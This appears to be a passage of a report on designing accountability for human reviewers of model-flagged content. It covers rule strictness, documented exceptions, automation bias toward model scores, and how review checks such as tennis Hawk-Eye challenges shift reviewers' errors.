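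The norms of the reviewer's group also matter. In two further studies, self-focused norms, which put the individual first, weakened the effect of process accountability on conformity errors. Other-focused norms, which put the group first, weakened the effect of outcome accountability on deviation errors. Patil's (2014) doctoral dissertation, *Systemic incongruity*, reports a similar pattern in two laboratory experiments. Combining collectivist values with outcome accountability, or individualist values with process accountability, helped control both kinds of error. Patil argues that the conflicting signals make people move back and forth between the details of a case and the bigger picture.

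Patil also studied working supervisors. Those with collectivist values and a process system preferred employees who conform, while those with individualist values and an outcome system preferred employees who deviate. Supervisors in the mixed combinations had no clear preference. A supervisor's preference could easily undermine a written policy. If the lead who writes the appraisals likes rule-followers, reviewers will make few exceptions, even where the handbook allows them.

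Patil and Tetlock (2014) argue in *Punctuated incongruity* that the advice managers often hear, to avoid sending mixed signals, rests on a debatable assumption that employees lack the mental capacity and resilience to deal with them. Still, a lead can't easily give a team new values. Norms are probably more useful for predicting which error a team is prone to than for correcting it.

### Two rules with opposite leanings

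In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers argue that a scheme for holding intelligence analysts accountable can only change the mix of their errors, unless it changes how they process information or what information they have. A written rule largely sets that mix in advance, so a reviewer who always follows the rule will share its leaning toward false alarms or misses.

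In this invented example, a model flags 1,000 items, of which 100 are real cases. Under a broad rule, reviewers escalate an item if they find any one of several warning signs, which catches 95 real cases and raises 400 false alarms. Under a strict rule, they escalate only if several signs occur together, which catches 60 real cases and raises 30 false alarms.

The table compares three ways reviewers could use each rule. They could follow it every time, reverse it on a random 20% of flags, or correct 20% of its errors and follow it everywhere else. The second represents departures made without any insight, and the third would take very good judgement. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

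| Rule and how reviewers use it | Real cases caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | d′ | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 13 | Cost if a miss costs 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, always followed | 95 | 400 | 1.78 | 425 | 465 | 575 |
| Broad, reversed at random on 20% of flags | 77 | 420 | 0.82 | 535 | 719 | 1,225 |
| Broad, 20% of its errors corrected | 96 | 320 | 2.12 | 340 | 372 | 460 |
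| Strict, always followed | 60 | 30 | 2.09 | 230 | 550 | 1,430 |
| Strict, reversed at random on 20% of flags | 56 | 198 | 0.92 | 418 | 770 | 1,738 |
| Strict, 20% of its errors corrected | 68 | 24 | 2.40 | 184 | 440 | 1,144 |

Reviewers who always follow the rule make only conformity errors. Under the broad rule, 400 of their 405 errors are false alarms, while under the strict rule, 40 of 70 are misses. A manager who expects process accountability to produce conformity therefore still needs to know the rule to predict which error will be more common.

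Random departures from a rule mostly increase whichever error the rule keeps low. Under the broad rule, misses rise from 5 to 23, while false alarms rise only from 400 to 420. Under the strict rule, false alarms rise from 30 to 198, while misses rise only from 40 to 44. In both cases d′ falls by more than half, because reversing decisions at random brings them closer to chance. Well-chosen departures reduce both errors and raise d′ by about 0.3.

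Real reviewers who are held accountable for outcomes will fall somewhere between these two patterns. Where they fall probably depends on how much they can learn from their results. They can usually learn more from reviewing card payments than from reviewing chats.

### Which way the default should lean

The broad rule avoids 35 misses but adds 370 false alarms, so it is the better rule if a miss does more than about 10.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the rule is too strict or too broad, good exceptions may not make up for it. When a miss is 35 times as harmful as a false alarm, reviewers who skilfully correct a fifth of the strict rule's errors still do about twice as much harm as reviewers who follow the broad rule blindly (1,144 against 575, in units of one false alarm). When a miss is 5 times as harmful, following the strict rule blindly does less harm than applying the broad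 one skilfully (230 against 340). Skilful exceptions to the worse rule can do less harm than blindly following the better one only when the ratio is near 10.6, for example at 13.

One organisation may need some rules that favour dismissing a flag and others that favour escalating it. A requirement of imminent and credible risk, like OpenAI's for notifying the police, favours dismissal. The rule for passing a chat to a second reviewer can favour escalation, since a false alarm there takes some staff time but does not send officers to someone's home.

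Tetlock and Mellers recommend telling analysts how the organisation weighs false alarms against misses. A manager might tolerate dozens of false alarms to avoid missing one rare, grave event, but weigh the two errors equally for more common events. A review rule could likewise state, for each category of flag, how many false alarms the organisation would accept to avoid one miss. Otherwise, a reviewer handling a flag that the rule doesn't cover has to guess which error the organisation considers worse.

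### How tight to make the rule

A tight standard sets the decision once certain facts are present, while a loose standard sets only what the reviewer must consider and explain. The US intelligence agencies' analytic standards, which Tetlock and Mellers list, are mostly loose. They require analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives where appropriate.

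Process accountability seems to have a different effect when the standard is loose. In an experiment in *What I do or how I do it* (2021), business students ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They had a note from the previous manager with settings for price, recipe and location that had made a steady profit. Some students expected to justify their strategy, some their profit, some both and some neither. For the 211 students analysed, the researchers recorded when each stopped trying new locations. At any given point, students who expected to justify their profit were about 1.5 times as likely to stop as those who did not, while students who expected to justify their strategy were about 0.6 times as likely to stop as those who did not.

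This appears to contradict Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, but the students only had to explain their own thinking, not show that they had followed the previous manager's settings. The researchers accept that people could fall back on an established procedure if there were one. So conformity may come from checking compliance with a fixed rule rather than from asking for reasons.

The benefit of asking for reasons is uncertain. Students accountable only for strategy explored in about as many rounds as those accountable for nothing. Students accountable for both strategy and profit explored more than those accountable only for profit, and this difference was clearer. A team that already judges results therefore has some reason to ask for explanations too. In surveys of 361 and 438 employees, people who felt more accountable for their process also reported more exploration, but surveys can't show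 which led to the other.

Many organisations choose tight rules because they want different reviewers to treat the same flag alike. In *Accountable for What?*, Aleksovska (2021) tested whether criteria make people's decisions more alike by asking 151 public administration graduates, most of them civil servants, to recommend one of three projects for reducing plastic waste and justify their choice. Some received detailed criteria, some received general criteria, and some relied on their professional experience. Those without criteria agreed with one another the most. In a second experiment with 84 students, those without criteria again agreed more, and those with detailed criteria wrote shorter justifications.

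These experiments are weak evidence against tight rules, because the participants had little at stake, none of the projects was the correct answer, and the students given detailed criteria did not report clearer criteria than the students given none. But they are a good reason to test whether a rule makes decisions more consistent. A team could give the same 50 flags to several reviewers, give the draft rule to half of the reviewers, and compare how often reviewers agree within each group.

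Tight rules suit flags whose warning signs mean the same thing in every case, while looser rules are better when the meaning depends on context. Teams can also combine the two. Tetlock and Mellers describe how some financial firms set limits on risk and reward staff for the returns they make within those limits. Staff who break the limits can lose their jobs even if they make a lot of money. A review team could similarly forbid reviewers from closing any chat that contains a named target and a date, and leave other chats to their judgement.

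### What a documented exception should require

If the rule is tight, reviewers need a way to depart from it openly. They can write a short note recording which fact the rule leaves out and how likely they think the flag is to be real. They should write it when they make the decision, before anyone knows the outcome.

When misses are worse than false alarms, a reviewer needs more evidence to dismiss a flag that the rule would escalate than to escalate one that the rule would dismiss. Suppose a miss is as bad as 13 false alarms. Exceptional dismissals then have to be right 13 times for every time they are wrong to do as well as the rule, while exceptional escalations have to be right only once in 14. The note for an exceptional dismissal should therefore give positive evidence that the item is harmless, while one sentence about a worrying detail may be enough for an exceptional escalation.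 If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, either kind of exception has to be right more than half the time to improve on the rule.

In the example, about 4% of the flags that the strict rule dismisses are real. One extra warning sign could lift such a flag above the 7% threshold, which applies when a miss is considered 13 times as bad as a false alarm. About 19% of the flags that the broad rule escalates are real, so a reviewer needs fairly strong evidence that a flag is false to bring it below the threshold. A team with a broad rule can therefore expect to spend more time on its exceptions.

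Reviewers will write these notes only if they expect a fair hearing. In their 2014 review, Patil and colleagues argue that people are more willing to abandon a poor procedure when they can explain themselves to someone receptive. They think a hearing can also help under outcome accountability, because it lets people give up a good result when achieving it would violate the organisation's other values. A reviewer who is accountable for catching real cases could then refuse to search a user's unrelated private messages, and explain why.

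### When to revise the rule

Exception notes also help a team revise the rule. Patil and colleagues point out that people held accountable only for outcomes may find better methods that their colleagues never learn, because nobody has paid attention to how they work. If a team groups its notes by reason, it can see which exceptions recur and check how often they were right.

The number of cases needed depends on the cost ratio. At a ratio of 13, a type of flag deserves escalation if more than 1 in 14 are real. If a team finds no real case among 40 flags of one type, the true share is probably lower than that, since a share of exactly 1 in 14 would produce such a run only about 5% of the time. The team can then make dismissal the rule for that type. At a ratio of 35, the team would need more than 100 flags without a real case. A busy team might collect these in a week and a small one in a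 year, so it makes more sense to schedule revisions by the number of cases than by the calendar. Someone must also find out which flags were real, which is difficult for those that reviewers dismissed.

Constant small changes to the rules make reviewers' accuracy hard to measure, because, as Tetlock and Mellers note, measuring it requires a consistent threshold. If the rule changes every few days, nobody can tell whether a rise in false alarms came from the reviewers or from the new wording. Teams should make changes in batches and record which version of the rule applied to each decision. A change to the flagging model is a good reason to revise sooner. For example, if real cases become easier to tell from harmless ones, the old cut-off may no longer give the best trade-off between false alarms and misses.

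### Signs that reviewers follow the rule too closely or too loosely

When reviewers follow a rule too closely, they tend to agree with one another and make the same mistakes. Their errors cluster in a few types of flag and mostly lean the same way as the rule, toward false alarms or toward misses. Users may repeatedly win appeals about the same type of post, while the case notes cite the relevant clause and hardly mention what the post said. Reviewers may also dismiss an obviously worrying chat because it lacks one of the listed signs.

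Few exceptions can also be a warning sign, depending on how often the rule is wrong. In the example, the strict rule is wrong on 70 of 1,000 flags and the broad rule on 405. Nobody could identify all of these errors in advance, but 20 exceptions per 1,000 flags would be reasonable under the strict rule and suspiciously few under the broad one.

When reviewers follow a rule too loosely, the decision depends on who gets the flag. Exceptions are common but no more accurate than the rule would have been, and the reasons for them are vague or differ between reviewers. The error that the rule normally prevents often rises first. A team with a strict rule should therefore watch for a jump in false alarms, and a team with a broad rule should watch for misses, which are harder to see.

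Seeded cases can show whether reviewers err more by following the rule or by departing from it. Some should be flags where the rule gives the wrong answer, and others should be flags that look unusual but where the rule gives the right answer. If reviewers mostly fail the first kind, they need a looser rule or an easier way to record exceptions. If they mostly fail the second kind, their lead should ask for better reasons before accepting a departure.

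## Keeping reviewers from deferring to the model's flag

Reviewers can conform to the model as well as to a written rule. A review screen may show a score, a category or a suggested action beside the flagged item, and a busy reviewer can go along with it. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine's signal instead of checking for themselves. Reviewers are employed to correct the model's mistakes, and one who always agrees with it corrects none. Holding people accountable reduced this bias in some experiments, but in others it had no effect or led people to ignore good advice.

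### Following a wrong signal and overlooking a missing one

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong signal, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine did not signal it.

In flag review, a commission error can be a false alarm or a miss, depending on what the model suggests. Escalating a harmless chat because the screen labels it "high risk" is a false alarm, while dismissing a real threat because its score is low is a miss. Omission errors are misses. For example, a reviewer may read the message that the model highlighted and overlook a worse one earlier in the conversation. Reviewers can overlook harm in unflagged items only if the team gives them such items to read.

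Scores and labels probably sway reviewers more than a flag alone does. If only one flag in ten is correct, reviewers soon learn that a flag is weak evidence, but a high score may still persuade them.

### Early experiments in a flight simulator

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka measured both errors in 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid sometimes failed, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

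The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On the other six it gave a wrong prompt, which students could have caught by checking the gauges or the map. They followed an average of 3.92 of these prompts, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. At those rates, the aid would stop helping overall if it failed on roughly a fifth of events, although people would probably rely less on an aid that failed so often.

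Too much trust does not fully explain these errors. On average, students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they still followed its wrong prompts. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, which is one reason to think that making people accountable might help.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify every prompt, added the word "Verify" to the prompts on some screens, and had some students work in pairs. None of these measures led students to follow fewer wrong prompts or miss fewer events that came without a prompt. Teaching students about these two errors and how to prevent them reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed (2.59 of 6, against 3.84 after ordinary training), but not the number of unprompted events they missed. Telling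 reviewers in a handbook to check every flag themselves may therefore change very little.

### Tests of accountability with automated aids

In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable for anything. Wilkins (2019) reviewed the research on accountability and automation in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* and found only one other published study, Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In that study, 52 students searched simulated combat scenes with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced errors there as well.

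The 2000 experiment supports outcome accountability, because performance and accuracy are outcomes. But the gauges in Skitka's flight simulator were always right, so pressure to get the answer right was also pressure to check the gauges, and checking them settled the matter. A reviewer who reads a whole conversation may still not know whether the threat in it is serious. Accountability can make reviewers look harder, but how many errors that prevents depends on how much evidence the conversation contains.

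Results were less encouraging for professional pilots, whose performance in simulated flights did not change significantly when they were held accountable (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias*, 1998). However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had described the same pattern among both students and pilots, and those who felt accountable also made fewer errors.

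This may mean that accountability works only when people feel accountable. It may equally mean that careful people both check more and describe themselves as accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. In the 1998 study, the researchers found the pattern only when they went back to the data later, which makes it weaker evidence. Experienced pilots may also have felt accountable already, so the experimenters could add little, and the same could be true of experienced reviewers.

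Just reminding people of their responsibility seems to have little effect. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who learned that they were responsible for the decision did not. As far as the experiment's description shows, however, nobody was going to ask them to justify the decision afterwards. Where accountability does work, nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because most experiments have been short, as Wilkins points out.

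### Deference to AI advice

The early aids were little more than alarms, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with current AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

The measured effect of wrong AI advice ranges from small to very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where people identified aircraft with the help of an AI, wrong advice misled members of the public in 9.0% of cases and cadets at West Point, the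 US military academy, in 3.9%. That study could not measure omission errors, because participants always received advice.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) partly explains the range. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger when online participants did tasks they had no stake in. The radiologists are an exception, so professional experience alone does not reliably prevent it.

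Few of these studies separate a change in sensitivity from a change in threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) does. In it, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. A control group worked without help. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One saw it alone, one with an explanation, and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

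Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold, c, did. Compared with the control group, c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34 in the three groups that received recommendations, so those participants needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The drop was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. In the group without a recommendation, c was lower by only 0.09, which could be chance. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no more stable.

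Because d′ stayed about the same, the fall in c is good evidence that people became readier to say yes. If c also fell by 0.34 for reviewer A, who makes 20 misses and 180 false alarms in 1,000 flags, misses would drop to about 12 and false alarms would rise to about 278. That is an improvement only if a miss does more harm than about 12 false alarms. Benk and Miller's participants were very strict at baseline, with a c of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards a neutral threshold. A team that worries about misses might welcome such a shift, but it should choose its threshold deliberately rather than let the screen design set it by accident.

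### When others can see that a reviewer agreed with the model

An experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) suggests that recording how often each reviewer agrees with the model, in the hope of reducing deference, can backfire. Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". For each picture, the worker chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. The AI was right 85% of the time, more often than any worker was alone.

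A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

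Workers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of pictures, against 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy was 76.4%, against 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at recognising wrong recommendations. Almog simulated the other workers rejecting a similar number of extra recommendations at random, and the result was almost identical to that of the workers whose switching was visible. Assuring the specialist that all the workers had strong records, and telling the workers so, made no difference.

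The workers were right to expect a penalty. Almog later asked some of them to score one another, with pay that depended on picking accurate partners. They marked people down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer. Most of all, the workers seem to have feared looking unsure of their own judgement.

Radiologists reacted in the opposite way to a different kind of record. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, and analysed the results of five of the radiologists. The radiologists first read the X-rays without AI results. In later sessions they saw results that they believed came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The researchers told them in one session that the AI's results would be kept on file, and in another that they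 would not.

| Share of wrong decisions on the images where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms (8 healthy patients the AI called abnormal) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Misses (4 cancers the AI called normal) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the AI's results on record raised false alarms significantly. Misses also rose, but that could be chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when its result is on record. The study was small, with five radiologists and 12 wrong results, and keeping the record had a much smaller effect than seeing a wrong result at all.

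The results of the two experiments are consistent if people adjust to whatever criticism they expect. The freelancers expected the specialist to think less of them for relying on the AI, and the radiologists may have imagined being asked why they had overruled it. The radiologists' worry has some basis, since *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports that a physician who follows AI advice can face less liability. A team lead who asks questions only about overruled flags will probably get more deference, while one who praises independence may get more disagreement that is no better than random.

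*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered trial that could separate some of these pressures. Participants forecast demand for products with an AI's help. In one experiment with about 400 people, either the participant or an outside analytics team is responsible for the AI's errors. Another experiment of the same size will separately vary liability (who bears the blame), auditability (whether anyone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI's output).

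The trial's main measure is how much weight people give to advice, meaning how far they move from their first forecast towards the AI's. Someone who first forecasts 100 units, sees an AI forecast of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The trial also measures forecast error, but that measure doesn't distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low, so the results won't show how each kind of accountability affects false alarms and misses. The trial is due to run until December 2027.

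### Asking for a first judgement before showing the score

A team can also set the review screen to hide the model's score, category and suggested action until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Benk and Miller's results are consistent with this, since people who received no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as the control group. They were also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

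Making a judgement first does not stop people from deferring to the AI afterwards. Workers in Almog's study always chose first, but when the AI disagreed, those whose switching was private took its answer 64% of the time. This was usually sensible because the AI was so accurate, but a reviewer whose model is often wrong would need to be more selective.

Recording the first judgement also lets a team measure deference directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, counts automation bias as cases in which a correct first judgement gives way to a wrong AI output. A review team can do the same with seeded cases, and also count the wrong first judgements that the score corrected. Suppose that after seeing the score, a reviewer dismisses 12 real cases and 30 harmless items that they had first meant to escalate. The score has prevented 30 false alarms but caused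 12 misses, which is a net harm if a miss is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The lead should not grade reviewers on their first judgements, because a reviewer who would lose marks for changing their mind has a reason to ignore a correct score. If time is short, the team could ask for first judgements only in its most serious categories or on a random share of flags.

### Asking for reasons when reviewers agree

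If reviewers must write a note to overrule the model but not to agree with it, the extra work can make them more likely to defer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

A tight review rule requires reviewers to write a note when they make an exception. If the rule amounts to doing what the model suggests, these notes can lead reviewers to defer to its flag. One solution is to ask for an equally short note whether they agree or disagree with the model. Another is to tell reviewers in advance that the lead will ask for reasons on, say, one decision in ten, drawn at random from both agreements and disagreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise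 recommends reviewing both, and adds that overruling the system should not hurt reviewers' careers when managers also measure speed. Both of its recommendations are advice rather than experimental findings.

The notes should cite something in the item, such as a named person or a date. "The model scored it 0.9" is not a reason, because the reviewer could write it without opening the chat. Having to explain their judgements did not make people more accurate in the Berlin and Basel experiments, so even good notes may not make reviewers much more accurate. The stronger argument for requiring notes whether reviewers agree or disagree with the flag is that they can't avoid writing one by agreeing.

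Some systems ask for a signature instead, which takes less time. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* compared scenarios in which physicians did or did not have to sign in response to AI advice, but it studied trust and professional identity, so it doesn't show whether signing prevents errors. Paying reviewers for good decisions is another option, and financial incentives reduced over-reliance among the 180 participants in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025).

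When the lead reads the notes, they should check whether each agreement or disagreement with the model was correct, and tell reviewers that this is what counts. The lead should not judge reviewers by their agreement rate, because a reviewer with an accurate model ought to agree with it often.

### Stating how often the model is wrong

Reviewers can do better if they know the model's error rate, and the wording seems to matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students played clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Although the first two statements are equivalent, the students who read "20% wrong" were less inclined to follow the AI's incorrect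 suggestions.

In a further experiment, a general warning about AI errors also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. But in a third experiment, people who had read the warning and worked with the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between an AI that produced false positives and one that produced false negatives, so there is no sign that a warning protects against only one kind of error.

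People can also keep making a model's errors after they stop using it. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants who had worked with a biased AI did this when they classified samples alone. A team could therefore first train new reviewers on cases without scores, so that they form their own standard before they see the model's.

Error rates for each type of flag and range of scores are more useful than a single rate for the whole model. For example, the screen might show that, of the last 200 flags of this type with a similar score, 10 were real and 190 were not. This gives the reviewer a starting probability to compare with the threshold from the cost ratio.

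Reviewers who hear that 95% of flags are wrong, but don't hear the cost ratio, may start to dismiss flags by reflex. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. Teams should also be careful about adding explanations to the score. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact message that triggered the flag makes checking easy, while a fluent paragraph on why the user seems dangerous may only make the label more convincing.

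### Putting unflagged items in the queue

First judgements, notes and error rates mostly address commission errors. Omission errors are harder to reduce, and nothing in Skitka's second experiment reduced them. A team can try to reduce them by adding a random sample of unflagged items to the queue without marking them. Reviewers then cannot assume that the model has found everything that matters, and the team gets some idea of how many real cases the model fails to flag. This seems sensible, but the support for it comes more from reasoning than from direct experiments.

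Random samples are a poor way to find rare cases. If one unflagged chat in 1,000 is a real case, a team has to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Adding items that scored just below the model's cut-off should find more cases, but only the purely random items give a fair estimate of the overall rate. Reading unflagged private messages also intrudes on people's privacy, which is a reason to keep the sample small or use public posts where possible.

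Hiding which items the model flagged also deprives reviewers of useful evidence. If 10% of flagged chats contain a real problem but only 0.1% of unflagged ones do, the flag should influence the final decision. The system can reveal the flag and the score after the reviewer records a first judgement.

Reviewers can also make omission errors within a flagged item. A team can test for these with some seeded cases in which the model highlights a harmless message and a serious one appears elsewhere in the conversation. A reviewer who dismisses such cases is probably reading only the highlighted message.

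Highlighting may help reviewers catch cancers that the AI misses. In a final session, Bernstein and colleagues drew a box around the suspicious area whenever the AI classified an X-ray as abnormal. Four cancers had no box because the AI wrongly classified them as normal. The radiologists' miss rate on these was 20.7%, compared with 33.0% in the session with the same instructions but no boxes. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on the other images and left more attention for these four. Practice may also have contributed, because the session with boxes always came last.

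## Checking and overruling reviewers: how a second look shifts their errors

Most review teams have some way of checking reviewers' decisions, such as user appeals, a second review of serious cases, or a team lead re-reading a sample. These checks correct mistakes, but reviewers who expect them may also decide differently. If a check finds only one kind of error, or makes one kind more embarrassing, reviewers may make more of the other kind. The best measurements of this effect come from professional sport, where cameras record the right answer for every decision, including those that nobody checks.

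### How players challenge a call in tennis

In 2006 the top tennis tournaments began letting players challenge officials' calls on whether a ball landed in or out. After a challenge, the camera system Hawk-Eye, which has an average error of 3.6 mm, shows on a large stadium screen where the ball landed, and its reading replaces a wrong call. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when it fails. Officials make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's reading.

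An official who calls a ball "out" stops play, much as a reviewer who escalates a flag triggers some action. A wrong "out" call is therefore like a false alarm, and a wrong "in" call is like a miss.

A wrong "out" call is harder to correct than a wrong "in" call. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the challenger normally wins the point. But a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and then award the point or have it replayed. The players can dispute that decision too.

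### More wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's singles tennis matches from 2005 to 2008. In 109 of them, from seven tournaments, Hawk-Eye tracked the ball but players could not challenge calls. The other 589, from 28 tournaments, allowed challenges. The records do not include the officials' original calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a player hit a ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in. Where a challenge had reversed a call, the researchers first undid the reversal.

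Without challenges, about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line were wrongly called "in". With challenges, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with challenges. That drop alone could be due to chance, but the drop for balls 20 to 40 mm inside was clearer, at 7.7 points.

Overall, the officials did not become less accurate, though they might have if they had relied on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes. Their error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be chance. But on the hardest calls, serves landing within 20 mm of the line, their error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32%.

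If we treat an "out" call as an escalation, we can calculate sensitivity and threshold from the published counts for balls within 100 mm of the line. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.19 without challenges and 2.30 with them, a rise small enough to be chance. The threshold (c) rose from −0.06 to 0.04, so officials wanted slightly stronger evidence before calling a ball out. The shift looks small because most of these balls were easy to call. Among balls within 20 mm of the line, the share that officials called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%.

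The chance of being overruled does not explain why officials shifted towards calling balls in. Challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so officials who only wanted to avoid reversals should have called more balls out. Almog and colleagues think officials were avoiding reversals of "out" calls, which are more awkward. Officials may also have learned from the screen that they had been calling too many balls out. Without challenges they made about three wrong "out" calls for every two wrong "in" calls, and with challenges the numbers were almost equal.

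Tournaments weren't randomly assigned to allow challenges, and nearly all the matches without challenges came first. A leading official of the time told the researchers, however, that the pool of umpires, their training and their instructions had not changed. When the researchers compared only events they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. The data also cover whole crews, in which a chair umpire can overrule up to nine line judges, so they can't show how any one person changed.

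### How officials react after a reversal

Comparisons within the same match avoid some of these problems. After Hawk-Eye reversed a wrong "out" call, the officials called more of the later close balls in, and after it reversed a wrong "in" call, they called more of them out.

Almog and colleagues also compared reversed calls with calls that players had challenged and Hawk-Eye had upheld. Officials moved 11.5 points further towards "in" after a reversed "out" call than after an upheld one. They moved 6.7 points further towards "out" after a reversed "in" call than after an upheld one, though this could be chance. Officials seem to react more to a reversed "out" call than to a reversed "in" call, but the difference was significant in only one analysis and not in the comparison with upheld calls.

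### What the shift does to the value of review

People may change how they decide once a checking system is in place. Someone deciding whether to pay for one would miss that change if they only worked out how many current errors it would correct. The table gives errors per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| Errors per 100 close calls | No challenges | With challenges, original calls | With challenges, after corrections |
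|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "out" calls (false alarms) | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
| Wrong "in" calls (misses) | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |

The simple method predicts 3.68 fewer errors per 100 calls, but the actual drop was 4.86. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and corrections have no drawbacks, review was therefore worth about 32% more than the method suggests. However, the officials' shift added wrong "in" calls, and Almog and colleagues calculate that the method overstates the value of review once a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call. If it is ten times as harmful, review was worth about 11% less than predicted.

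Correcting a mistake also has downsides, such as having to replay a point or, in flag review, having to apologize and restore an account. If these are as bad as leaving the mistake uncorrected, corrections gain nothing, and the only benefit left in the tennis data is that officials made about 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 calls before any correction.

Both kinds of final error fell in tennis because challenges corrected a good share of the wrong calls. Original wrong "in" calls rose from 5.61 to 6.19, so challenges had to correct about 9% of them just to bring them back to the earlier level. A team that re-reads 2% of its dismissals can't correct that many misses. If its reviewers shifted as much as the tennis officials did, it could end up with more misses than it would without the check, although reviewers would probably react less to such a rare check.

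### Baseball's automated strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and an automated system decides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one for each that fails.

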